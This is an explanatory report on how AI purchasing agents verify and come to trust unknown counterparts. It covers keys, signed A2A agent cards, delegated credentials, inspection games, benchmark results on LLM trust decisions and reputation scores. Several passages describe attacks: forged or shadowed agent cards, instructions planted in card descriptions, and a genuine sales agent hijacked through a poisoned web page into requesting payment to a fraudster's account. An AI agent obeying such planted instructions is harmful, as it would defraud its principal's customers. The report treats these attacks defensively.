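The purchasing agent can use the same method when the stranger asks it to keep Thursday's loading bay free. It sends a code to the supplier's address on file and reserves the bay only after the stranger returns the code. A hostile agent then can't fill the manufacturer's calendar with fake deliveries unless it can read the supplier's mail.

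### Trust on first use

Administrators log in to remote computers with a program called SSH, and each of those computers has its own key. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes a simple way to handle keys that nobody has certified. On the first connection, the server sends its public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. The user's program accepts and stores the key without knowing whose it is. On every later connection, it checks that the server is using the same key.

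This is now called trust on first use. It lets a user recognise a party they have met before, but it doesn't establish who that party was. Suppose an impostor intercepts one connection in 1,000, at random. A user who never checked keys would have about a 10% chance of being deceived at least once in 100 connections. A user who stores keys is exposed only on the first connection, a 0.1% chance. If that happens, they will probably discover the fraud on the second connection, when the real server's key doesn't match the stored one.

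Ylonen and Lonvick advised against allowing unchecked first connections by default, but kept the option because people would not adopt a secure system that was hard to use, and the older programs were far worse. They also suggested that users could confirm a key by reading a short digest of it over the telephone.

The method suits agents less well when the stranger makes contact first. An SSH user chooses which computer to contact, so an impostor must already be in position when the user first connects. A fraudster can write to the purchasing agent before the real supplier does. If the agent then files the fraudster's key under the supplier's name, it will treat the real supplier as the impostor. It should file the key under something like "sender who wrote on 3 March" until it has confirmed the name some other way.

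### Certificates from third parties

Alternatively, a third party can vouch for the key. The supplier shows a certification authority that it controls its web domain, and the authority signs a certificate that links the domain to the supplier's public key. The supplier's agent sends this certificate to the purchasing agent, which checks the authority's signature, the domain name and the expiry date. The purchasing agent then sends a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, because the sender might have copied the certificate from someone else.

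The purchasing agent now needs to store only the authority's key, not one for every firm it might meet. But as Ylonen and Lonvick note, this places a lot of trust in the central authority. If the authority is careless, every agent that relies on it will accept false certificates. A valid certificate can also mislead, because a fraudster can get one for a domain it has registered one letter away from the supplier's.

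### Postel's advice about faulty messages

If the certificate's expiry date is in the wrong format, the purchasing agent could work out the intended date or reject the certificate. Network engineers have argued about such cases for decades. Jon Postel, who edited the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, because people might read the specification in different ways.

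*The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018) argued against this advice. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards, published a revised version of the argument as RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). Thomson and Schinazi accept that software should survive faults and attacks, but not that it should silently tolerate messages that break the rules. If most programs tolerate an error, nobody fixes it, and every new program has to tolerate it too. For instance, some widely used web servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty field, so the makers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

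Thomson and Schinazi recommend rejecting faulty messages and explaining the error to whoever made it, so that it gets fixed. This advice is less suitable for software that nobody can update. The board approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that it applied everywhere.

The argument matters more for language models, which interpret input very liberally. A model given a credential with a misspelled field or an odd date will usually guess what the writer meant, and an attacker can exploit such guesses. The purchasing agent should therefore leave credential checks to ordinary software that accepts only the exact format. It can still safely accept loose wording in a question about Saturday deliveries. Some honest newcomers, especially small suppliers with home-made software, will lose a sale because of the strict checks, but a clear error message lets them fix the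 fault and try again.

### A meeting between two agents

The purchasing agent can now check the supplier's message using the A2A standard. It goes to the web domain that the manufacturer already has on file for the supplier, instead of replying to the sender. There it looks in a fixed place for an agent card, a file that lists an agent's name, skills and contact address. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so an agent that doesn't know the right domain must rely on the catalogue its owner has chosen.

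Next, the purchasing agent checks the card's signature. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the signer first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that both sides work from the same text. The purchasing agent puts the card into the same form, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the content.

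This guards against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the contact address. But the card may also state where to find the key, so an attacker can sign a false card with its own key and link to that key, and the signature will be valid. The purchasing agent therefore needs to get the key from the supplier's known domain or from its own records. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare is more careful, saying that a signature protects the card's contents and that whoever reads the card must decide separately whether to deal with the firm behind the key. Signatures are also optional in A2A.

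Even a validly signed card can contain planted instructions in its descriptions and example requests, so the purchasing agent should give it no more authority than it would give a stranger's email.

The supplier's agent then presents a delegated credential, which a principal signs to give an agent limited authority. In this one, the supplier authorises the holder of a certain key to offer existing customers up to 10% off until Friday. The purchasing agent checks the supplier's signature and sends a challenge to confirm that the other agent holds that key.

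Agents also pass authority on to one another. The supplier's sales agent might let a pricing agent make offers on its behalf, and the purchasing agent then has to check every link back to the supplier. Each agent can pass on only the authority it has, so a sales agent with a 10% limit can authorise offers of 5% but not 15%. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using extensions to OAuth 2.0 to carry these chains and evidence that the user consented. Websites already use OAuth to give one service access to a user's account on another without sharing the password.

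The purchasing agent next compares the credential with what the supplier's agent wants to do. The promised 5% discount is within the 10% limit, so the purchasing agent can accept the discount if the manufacturer has authorised it to make such deals. It still refuses the request for order data, because only the manufacturer can authorise the release of its data.

Finally, the purchasing agent acts and keeps a record of what it checked. If it lacks permission for a step, A2A lets it pause the task, mark it as needing authorisation and pass the request up to whoever gave it the task. Pausing doesn't grant that permission, and permission given for one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages. Ghumare advises sending any password or access token outside the conversation, because every agent in a chain can read what passes through it.

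### Six grounds for trust

Signatures are only one reason to rely on another agent. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six reasons, which it calls brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A brief is what this report calls a credential.

| Ground for trust | What it rests on | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A statement signed by a third party | Impersonation and invented qualifications | Careless issuers, and changes since the issuer signed |
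| Claim | The agent's own description | Almost nothing, though it helps agents find each other | Lies and honest mistakes |
| Proof | Evidence that a program ran as described | False reports of what the agent did | Harmful actions carried out correctly |
| Stake | A deposit the agent can lose | Cheating that gains less than the deposit | Undetected cheating, and attackers willing to pay |
| Reputation | Other parties' past experience | Repeated bad conduct | A first betrayal, and false reviews |
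| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Any action outside the limits | Harm done through permitted actions |

Only stake and reputation bear directly on how an agent is likely to behave, and neither guarantees good behavior. Constraint instead limits the damage if the purchasing agent has misjudged the other agent. In the trust threshold, constraint reduces L, while a credential raises p.

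A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, and leaves each firm to add more. This works well between firms that already know each other but poorly between strangers. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, a payment carries a signed "mandate" that records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit. The mandate shows that the user allowed a purchase, but not that the agent chose sensibly. ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, has public registries for agents' identities, reviews of agents and independent checks of their work. The checkers may have to put up a deposit.

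Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground is enough, and propose four tiers of precaution, T0 to T3:

- At T0, agents share public information on the strength of claims and whatever credentials are available.
- At T1, they make small, reversible commitments that require signed requests and modest deposits.
- At T2, serious commitments need strong proof or several independent checks, with a deposit matched to the worst likely loss.
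- At T3, where lives may depend on the result, all of these apply and a person must approve.

The question about Saturday deliveries belongs at T0 and the loading bay at T1. The order data is valuable enough for T2, but to prove that nobody has copied the file, the supplier would have to process it on special sealed hardware, which few cardboard firms have. Sending less data is far more practical. Hu and Rong proposed the tiers after comparing designs, and nobody has measured how much fraud the tiers would prevent.

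### Which specifications are standards

Many official-looking documents describe how agents can prove who they are, but they may be only drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, lets anyone post a draft, which lapses after six months unless its writers renew it. When an IETF working group adopts a draft, its engineers agree to work on it, but they may still change or abandon it.

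The July 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues is an individual submission. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework that builds on existing standards, has progressed further. By September a working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists another adopted draft, which would let a program prove that it is a genuine copy.

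| Specification | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHAP, SSH, OAuth 2.0 | Older methods of login and access | Published by the IETF |
| A2A 1.0 | Messages between agents, and agent cards | Stable since March 2026, run by an industry foundation |
| Kasselman and colleagues' framework | Identity and authority of agents | Adopted by an IETF working group, unfinished |
| Liu and colleagues' framework | Delegated credentials | Individual draft |
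| ERC-8004 | Public registries of agents | Draft under community review when last surveyed |
| AP2 | Authorised payments by agents | In use by some firms, not a formal standard |

The entry for ERC-8004 comes from Mao and colleagues, who surveyed the payment protocols in early 2026. They found no widely adopted reference version of AP2, but by August Google Cloud and PayPal were using AP2 to extend A2A into shopping.

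Governments are at an earlier stage. NIST, the US standards agency, asks in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how firms should issue and cancel agents' keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Two firms can use published standards to check each other's keys, but for now they have to agree between themselves on how to express what an agent may do.

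### Who shows credentials first

Each side would prefer the other to show its credentials first, because credentials reveal information. If the purchasing agent starts by showing a mandate to spend up to $2,000, the seller learns the most it can charge. A competitor may learn from the manufacturer's name alone that the firm is looking for a new supplier.

On the web, the server normally identifies itself first and the visitor may never do so. The visitor needs to know that it has reached the right bank, while the bank can show its home page to anybody. The supplier's message reverses this. The sender came uninvited and wants something of value, so it should identify itself before the purchasing agent reveals anything private. (A later section covers how ambassadors present their credentials.)

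A2A lets a firm publish a basic card for everyone and keep a fuller one for callers that have proved who they are. Another individual draft at the IETF would let an agent reveal only some of the fields on its card. In the usual method, the issuer hashes each field together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. The agent then shows the fields it chooses, with their random numbers, and the other side checks that they match the signed hashes. The purchasing agent could keep its spending limit hidden while proving that it is allowed to buy packaging.

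Once the supplier's agent has identified itself, the purchasing agent should disclose in return that it is an AI agent, whom it acts for, what kind of deal it may make and how to reach a responsible person. Otherwise, an honest supplier faces the same risk that the purchasing agent has just avoided. The purchasing agent doesn't have to reveal its price limit, its instructions or the names of rival bidders.

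Refusals can also reveal information. If the agent answers "no such order" to some questions and "you may not see that order" to others, a stranger can work out which orders exist by asking about many. Ghumare advises giving the same answer in both cases.

### The case for anonymity

Some honest parties have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may want an agent to ask a regulator how it protects people who report fraud. A patient may want to know the price of a test without giving the clinic their name. If agents must identify themselves for every question, somebody will have a record of both enquiries. Compulsory credentials also give power to whoever issues them, and may shut out small firms that the issuers are slow to approve.

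Even voluntary identification puts pressure on people who decline. Suppose 80 of every 100 senders are honest, and 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the hostile ones show a valid credential. Then 72 honest senders and 2 hostile ones have credentials, so 97% of that group is honest. The other 26 senders include 8 honest ones and 18 hostile ones, so only 31% are honest. A sender with a credential is now above the 90% that the order data required, but an honest sender that stays anonymous appears only 31% likely to be honest, down from 80% when nobody had credentials.

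Hu and Rong would accept pseudonyms for low-stakes dealings and require a link to a legal entity for high-stakes ones, so that victims have someone to hold responsible. This seems about right, as long as agents don't demand names just because it's easy. A manufacturer can sell boxes to an unnamed stranger that pays in advance, because it already has the money. It needs a legal name only when it might have to recover money or stop somebody misusing its data. If it needs to limit repeat abuse, it can require an identifier that the owner can't replace but that doesn't reveal who the owner is.

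### A real agent under somebody else's control

Suppose the supplier's genuine sales agent reads a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions. The agent then writes to every customer: "We have changed banks. Please pay the March invoice to this account." Its card is valid, it answers every challenge, and its key is the one the purchasing agent has stored for a year. The supplier has also authorised it to send invoices.

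More authentication won't help, because the agent still holds its key and would pass a new challenge even every minute. Some hardware can prove which program a computer is running, but the attacker changed only what the program read, so the agent would pass that check too. A good reputation makes matters worse, because customers have learned to pay this agent promptly.

The content of a request is better evidence of its honesty than the sender's identity. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 1,000 messages from the sales agent, and an attacker controls the sales agent when it sends two of them, both asking for payment to a new account. If the supplier also really does change banks once in that time, only one of the three requests to change accounts is genuine, even though the sender's identity is certain for all 1,000 messages.

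The supplier could have limited the damage by giving its agent a narrower credential that let it send invoices but not change bank details. The purchasing agent would then have rejected the request automatically. If the credential does cover bank details, the purchasing agent should hold the payment and have someone telephone the supplier on a number already on file. A supplier that really has changed banks will wait a little longer for its money, and the next section considers when such checks are worth the delay.

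Once the supplier discovers the attack, it can cancel the agent's credentials. Customers that don't check for cancellations will keep accepting the credentials until they expire, so a credential that lasts an hour is safer than one that lasts a year. If the supplier also replaces the agent's key, a purchasing agent that relies on stored keys will mistake the repaired agent for an impostor. To prevent this, the supplier should confirm the new key by telephone or sign it with a separate company key that the attacker never had.

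## How much checking is worth its cost

A ten-minute call to a supplier before paying into a new account may prevent the loss of a large payment. The same call would be a waste of time before answering a question about Saturday deliveries. Most requests fall between these two, and a short calculation helps an agent decide which ones to check.

Suppose an unfamiliar seller offers the purchasing agent cheap boxes but wants payment in advance. As in the trust threshold, p is the chance that the seller is honest, G is the gain from an honest one and L is the loss from a dishonest one. Before paying, the agent can look up the company and call its listed number, at a cost of c. The check has a detection rate d, the share of dishonest sellers that fail it, and a false-alarm rate f, the share of honest sellers that fail it. If the agent deals only with sellers that pass, checking first is worth

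p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

The first term is the gain from honest sellers that pass, and the second is the loss from dishonest ones that slip through. Let p = 0.8, d = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and measure money in hundreds of dollars, with G = 10, L = 50 and c = 1. The agent's options are then worth:

- Dealing unchecked: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, a loss of $200.
- Refusing: 0.
- Checking first: 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 5.6, a gain of $560.

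The check makes a bad bet worth taking. It also turns away one honest seller in 20. The manufacturer loses only $40 per offer on average from this, but the rejected seller loses the whole order. The formula leaves out that loss and the harm that waiting does to honest sellers, so a firm that wants to keep good suppliers should raise c to account for both.

### When a check stops paying

A check has to beat the better of the other two options. It beats refusing if p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L > c. It beats dealing unchecked if the losses it prevents exceed the good deals it blocks by more than its cost:

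(1 − p)dL − pfG > c.

With the numbers above, both conditions hold when p is between about 41% and 97%.

| Chance that the seller is honest | Deal unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −32 | −1.65 | Refuse |
| 50% | −20 | 1.25 | Check |
| 80% | −2 | 5.6 | Check |
| 90% | 4 | 7.05 | Check |
| 98% | 8.8 | 8.21 | Deal unchecked |

At p = 0.8, the check would be worth buying at any price up to $660.

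The value of checking depends on the stakes as well as the seller's honesty. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent with a customer address recorded 60 days ago. The agent can sensibly post routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They prove that, when an imperfect check is available at a reasonable cost, the best choice changes as the possible loss grows, from going ahead without a check, to checking first, to refusing without a check.

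In the box example, with p at 80%, the agent should deal without checking if it could lose less than about $780, check first if it could lose between that and $33,000, and refuse if it could lose more, because a seller that passes the check still has a 2.6% chance of being dishonest. A second check can make such a deal worth taking. If the possible loss is $50,000, dealing after one check leaves the agent $340 worse off on average than refusing, but requiring the seller to pass two checks leaves it about $440 better off. This works only if the checks fail for different reasons, unlike two emails to the same hijacked mailbox.

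Wang and colleagues also stress that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If the manufacturer would not send its full order data even to its real supplier, the purchasing agent gains nothing by checking the sender's identity before refusing. They built a program that chooses checks on this principle and tested it on 640 simulated tasks. The program spent 34% less on checking than a static policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

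### Checking an opponent who adapts

The calculation treats p as fixed, but a supplier that learns when the agent checks can cheat at other times. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Let B be what a cheat gains if nobody notices and F what it loses if the agent catches it. If the agent checks a share q of deliveries at random, cheating brings the supplier (1 − q)B − qF on average. This falls to zero when

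q = B/(B + F).

Suppose a regular supplier could save $200 by leaving some boxes out of a delivery, but would lose future business worth $1,800 if the manufacturer found out. The manufacturer's agent can remove the incentive to cheat by counting the boxes in 10% of deliveries. It must pick those deliveries at random, because a supplier that knew the agent counted every tenth delivery would cheat on the other nine.

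*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version of the game in which inspections, like real checks, sometimes miss a cheat. If the detection rate is d, the agent has to check a share B/[d(B + F)] of deliveries, or about 11% when d is 0.9. If this share exceeds 100%, checking alone can't deter the supplier.

Occasional checks work much less well on strangers. A seller with an easily replaced pseudonym loses almost nothing when the agent catches it, so F is close to zero and the agent has to check every time. A deposit lets the agent check less often. If the seller could steal $2,000 but would forfeit a $3,000 deposit when caught, checking 40% of orders is enough.

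The manufacturer also has to keep checking even when the checks find nothing. If suppliers all behaved, it would have a reason to stop counting boxes, and they would then have a reason to cheat again. In equilibrium both sides therefore act at random, and the share of suppliers that cheat equals the cost of a check divided by what the manufacturer gains from catching a cheat. If a count costs $30 and a catch is worth $200, 15% cheat. Neither B nor F affects this figure, so a harsher penalty leads to fewer checks but doesn't reduce cheating.

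*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) found that penalties can affect cheating after all when a limited number of players learn by copying more successful ones. In their simulations, heavy penalties suppressed cheating, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from cheating. Moderate penalties worked worst. These results depend on how the players learn, so they are an unreliable basis for setting a penalty.

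The manufacturer can do better by committing to its checks in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who commits to the equilibrium checking rate, and tells the other side, gets full compliance for as long as checks remain. Software is well suited to this because it can draw a random number before each delivery and keep to the committed rate even after fifty honest ones. Suppliers still have to believe that the program works as the manufacturer describes.

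A fixed budget of checks is weaker. Suppose the agent can check only one of the next three deliveries, the supplier can see when it does, and F equals B. By von Stengel's formula, the agent should check the first two deliveries with probability 25% each and the third with probability 50%. The agent favors the last delivery because the supplier can cheat freely once the check is used. Even so, a supplier that plans to cheat once gains half of B on average. To remove the incentive to cheat, the agent would have to check each delivery with probability 50%, which takes 1.5 checks on average instead of one.

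### Which checks language models buy

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios involving imperfect partners. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or pay for a backup. The instructions gave the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

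In 74 of the scenarios, the model could begin by paying to test one of two collaborators. A test was worth its fee in 42 of these. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 still bought a test in 29, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and Sol in none. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of these would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average.

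Some models also skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 bought no test in 8 of the 42 scenarios where one was worth its cost.

Ordinary work can also serve as a check. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more than the cheapest one but showed how reliable a partner was. Sonnet 5 took the cheapest option in 14 of them. But in seven related scenarios that offered an explicit audit of the partner, it bought the audit every time. A purchasing agent with the same habit would pay for a credit report on a new supplier but overlook what it could learn from a small trial order.

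These figures probably overstate how well the models would do in practice, because an agent dealing with a real stranger isn't told the relevant probabilities. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, so small differences in the results are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### How trust forms and breaks

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent pays to check a teammate. Four agents need a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows only one part. In each round, an agent can pass, spend a coin to work out another part for itself, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game removes an agent at random.

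Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and a script decided when the fourth gave wrong answers. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. This comparison separates a model's trust in a particular teammate from its general caution.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
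| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team much less, but they reacted very differently to a single early mistake. Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect teammate, while Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no memory, even though the teammate then gave ten correct answers in a row. Models could also lose trust they had already formed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9.

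The models also differed in whom they checked. After a teammate made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet aimed only about a quarter of theirs at that teammate, as if they had chosen at random.

Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at an agent that had made two mistakes in a row, but 24% when the two mistakes were several games apart, even though the latest mistake was more recent in that case. This may be reasonable, because an agent that an intruder has taken over will probably fail several times in a row, whereas isolated mistakes are more likely to be bad luck.

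Constant suspicion can do harm. In the games with an unreliable teammate, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of Gemini's deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. But hesitation is unusually dangerous in Chen's game. A purchasing agent that hesitates normally just loses a discount, so the result is a warning mainly for urgent work. The samples are also small, with five to ten runs for each pattern of mistakes.

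### Judging the record or the answer

An agent may remember who was right before and still ignore that record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed small models five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, then both peers' answers to a new question. They had trained the models on such problems, rewarding only correct final answers.

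In one test, the peers swapped roles, so the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. It should have fallen much more if they were relying on the record, so they were mostly judging the new answers. But they were not good at judging them independently. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

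Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model is first given only the record, and it describes each peer and names the most reliable one. It then answers the new question using that description and the peers' new answers. Large models named the right peer more than 85% of the time without special training. On a set of 40 hard science questions where three of four peers gave deliberately wrong answers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100%, a gain of only four correct answers.

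Relying on the record is dangerous because a peer with a good record can still be wrong. When that happened, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with this method fell by more than 40%. The customers of the hijacked sales agent were in the same position.

### A reputation score

A purchasing agent can also keep its record of each supplier as a number. The beta reputation system, which Audun Josang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, does this by counting good and bad experiences. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted it for language models. Let r be the good evidence about a supplier and s the bad, both starting at zero. After each order, the agent multiplies both by 0.9, so that old evidence fades, and adds 1 to r if the order went well or to s if it went badly. The supplier's score is

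(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

| Order | Result | r | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Good | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Good | 1.9 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Bad | 1.71 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Good | 2.54 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

An order can also count partly toward r and partly toward s. If the supplier kept three promises and broke one, the agent adds 0.75 to r and 0.25 to s.

A new supplier's score rises slowly, taking 16 perfect orders to get above 0.9. The score is also not the same as p, because a fraudster can earn a high score on small orders and then cheat on a large one. The agent should therefore be wary of using a score from $200 orders to approve a $20,000 one.

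### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Sarker and colleagues tested such scores in a series of 20 negotiations among the same five parties. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, and every negotiation had deals that suited all four honest parties, so they could always pass one without the saboteur. After each negotiation, the agents updated their trust in one another, using the beta system or one of two methods that left more to the model's judgment.

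In the main setting, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, but this hardly helped them reach deals. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 53% of games with beta scores and 47% without them. Those running on Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 45.5% with scores and 41.5% without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In most of the failed Gemini games, an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could have accepted, but one of them held out for more and voted against it alongside the saboteur. That party had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never realised that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

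Advice on how to use the scores helped Grok. In a second setting with fewer hard bargainers, it reached a deal in 35.5% of games with beta scores alone, and in 66% with the same scores plus the advice. When Sarker and colleagues gave it the advice but fixed every score at 0.5, it reached a deal in 49%, so accurate scores mattered too. The advice made little difference to Gemini.

Chu and Huang found a similar gap when they gave models the exact probabilities that a partner was reliable. Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its earlier mistakes but made five new ones. A firm can avoid part of this problem by having the model estimate p and having ordinary software compare dealing, checking and refusing. The estimate can often be rough. In the box example, checking is the best choice whenever p is between 41% and 97%, so estimates of 60% and 80% lead to the same decision.

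### After one failure

Models can rightly choose more protection after a partner fails than after it succeeds, but still pay for too much in both cases. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent should keep a basic contract if its partner's first job goes well, and switch to a contract that rewards performance if it goes badly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guarantee after a failure.

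The purchasing agent can calculate how much a failure should lower its trust in a supplier. Suppose it is 99% sure that a supplier is honest, and an order arrives short. If honest suppliers send a short order 2% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time, then out of 1,000 suppliers like this one, about 20 honest ones and 5 dishonest ones would send a short order, so the agent's confidence should fall to about 80%.

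With the stakes in the box example, that is low enough to justify checking before the next prepaid order. If the supplier passes, confidence returns to about 97.4%, just above the level at which routine checks stop paying. The agent can then go back to occasional random checks. It has no reason to check its other suppliers more often unless they share whatever caused the shortage, such as a careless carrier. (The next section covers forgiveness when two players meet repeatedly.)

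If the supplier sends another short order soon afterwards, confidence falls to about 60%, and passing one check raises it only to about 94%. The agent should then require a second, independent check before it pays in advance again. But if both orders were short because the same machine broke down, the agent should count them as one failure.

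## Reciprocity with an opponent of unknown type

A purchasing agent that expects to trade with a supplier again can influence the supplier's conduct without inspecting every delivery. If the supplier sends a short order, the agent can pay late for the next one, then return to paying on time once full orders resume. This gives a supplier that values the business a reason to send full orders. With a stranger, though, the agent has to act before it has seen any behavior to respond to, and without knowing whether the stranger is a supplier that reciprocates or a fraudster that never will.

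### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat, the shortest of the 14 entries, won the first tournament. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 63 entries, which tit-for-tat also won. In that tournament the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and games lasted between 63 and 308 rounds, with the players not knowing the length in advance.

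*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring a single opponent head to head, since a player that only copies the other side can never get ahead of it. Tit-for-tat scored well in total because most of its opponents cooperated with it, while the programs that defected most finished near the bottom. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation when the other side does, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

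Tit-for-tat's win depended somewhat on luck and heavily on which other programs were entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran code of the 63 programs working and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%. About 75% of all moves were cooperative, an unusually high share, because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

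Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time when up to four newer programs were added to the original field. But when Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272, the best of the old entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Researchers had trained most of the programs above it by computer. These programs cooperated with one another and took advantage of weaker opponents. An earlier paper, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

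The purchasing agent can't simply adopt the winning strategy, because how well reciprocity works depends on who else is in the market and how long they stay.

### When tit-for-tat sustains cooperation

Suppose the supplier's agent knows that the purchasing agent plays tit-for-tat. Defecting in every round earns it the same as it would against a grim player, so steady cooperation is at least as good if

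δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is 1/2 at the usual payoffs. But tit-for-tat forgives, which allows a second way to cheat. The supplier's agent can defect, accept one round of punishment while it cooperates, and then defect again, earning T, S, T, S and so on. Over each pair of rounds it gets T + δS, compared with R + δR for steady cooperation, so cheating in this way doesn't pay if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

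The threshold for δ is 2/3 at the usual payoffs, so tit-for-tat needs a longer relationship than grim does. At δ = 0.6, the supplier earns 7.5 by always cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and about 7.8 by alternating. In a relationship that short, the supplier therefore has a reason to cheat every other time, but not every time.

### The first move towards a stranger

Now suppose the purchasing agent doesn't know its opponent's type. A share p of strangers play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. The agent can either play tit-for-tat or always defect.

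At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 30 against a stranger that reciprocates, and permanent defection earns 14. Against a stranger that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for a total of 9, while permanent defection earns 10. Opening with cooperation therefore gains G = 16 against a reciprocator and loses L = 1 against a defector, which makes the trust threshold L/(G + L) equal to 1/17. The agent should open with cooperation if more than about 6% of strangers reciprocate.

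The loss is so small because the agent is exploited in only one round. The threshold is higher if that round can do real damage. If S is −50 instead of 0, as when a stranger gets something valuable in the first exchange, L is 51 and the threshold rises to 51/67, or 76%.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Gain from cooperating with a reciprocator | Share of reciprocators needed if S = 0 | Share needed if S = −50 |
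|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Cooperation never pays | Cooperation never pays |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 27% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 6% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 196 | 0.5% | 21% |

Advice to "be nice first" is therefore sound for the question about Saturday deliveries but poor for the order data. The agent can often start with a move that risks less. If the first exchange has the ordinary payoffs and only later ones put 50 at risk, the agent loses only 1 in identifying a permanent defector, and the threshold falls back to 6%. The calculation leaves out cheats that behave well until a large order comes along, and a small first exchange does not expose them.

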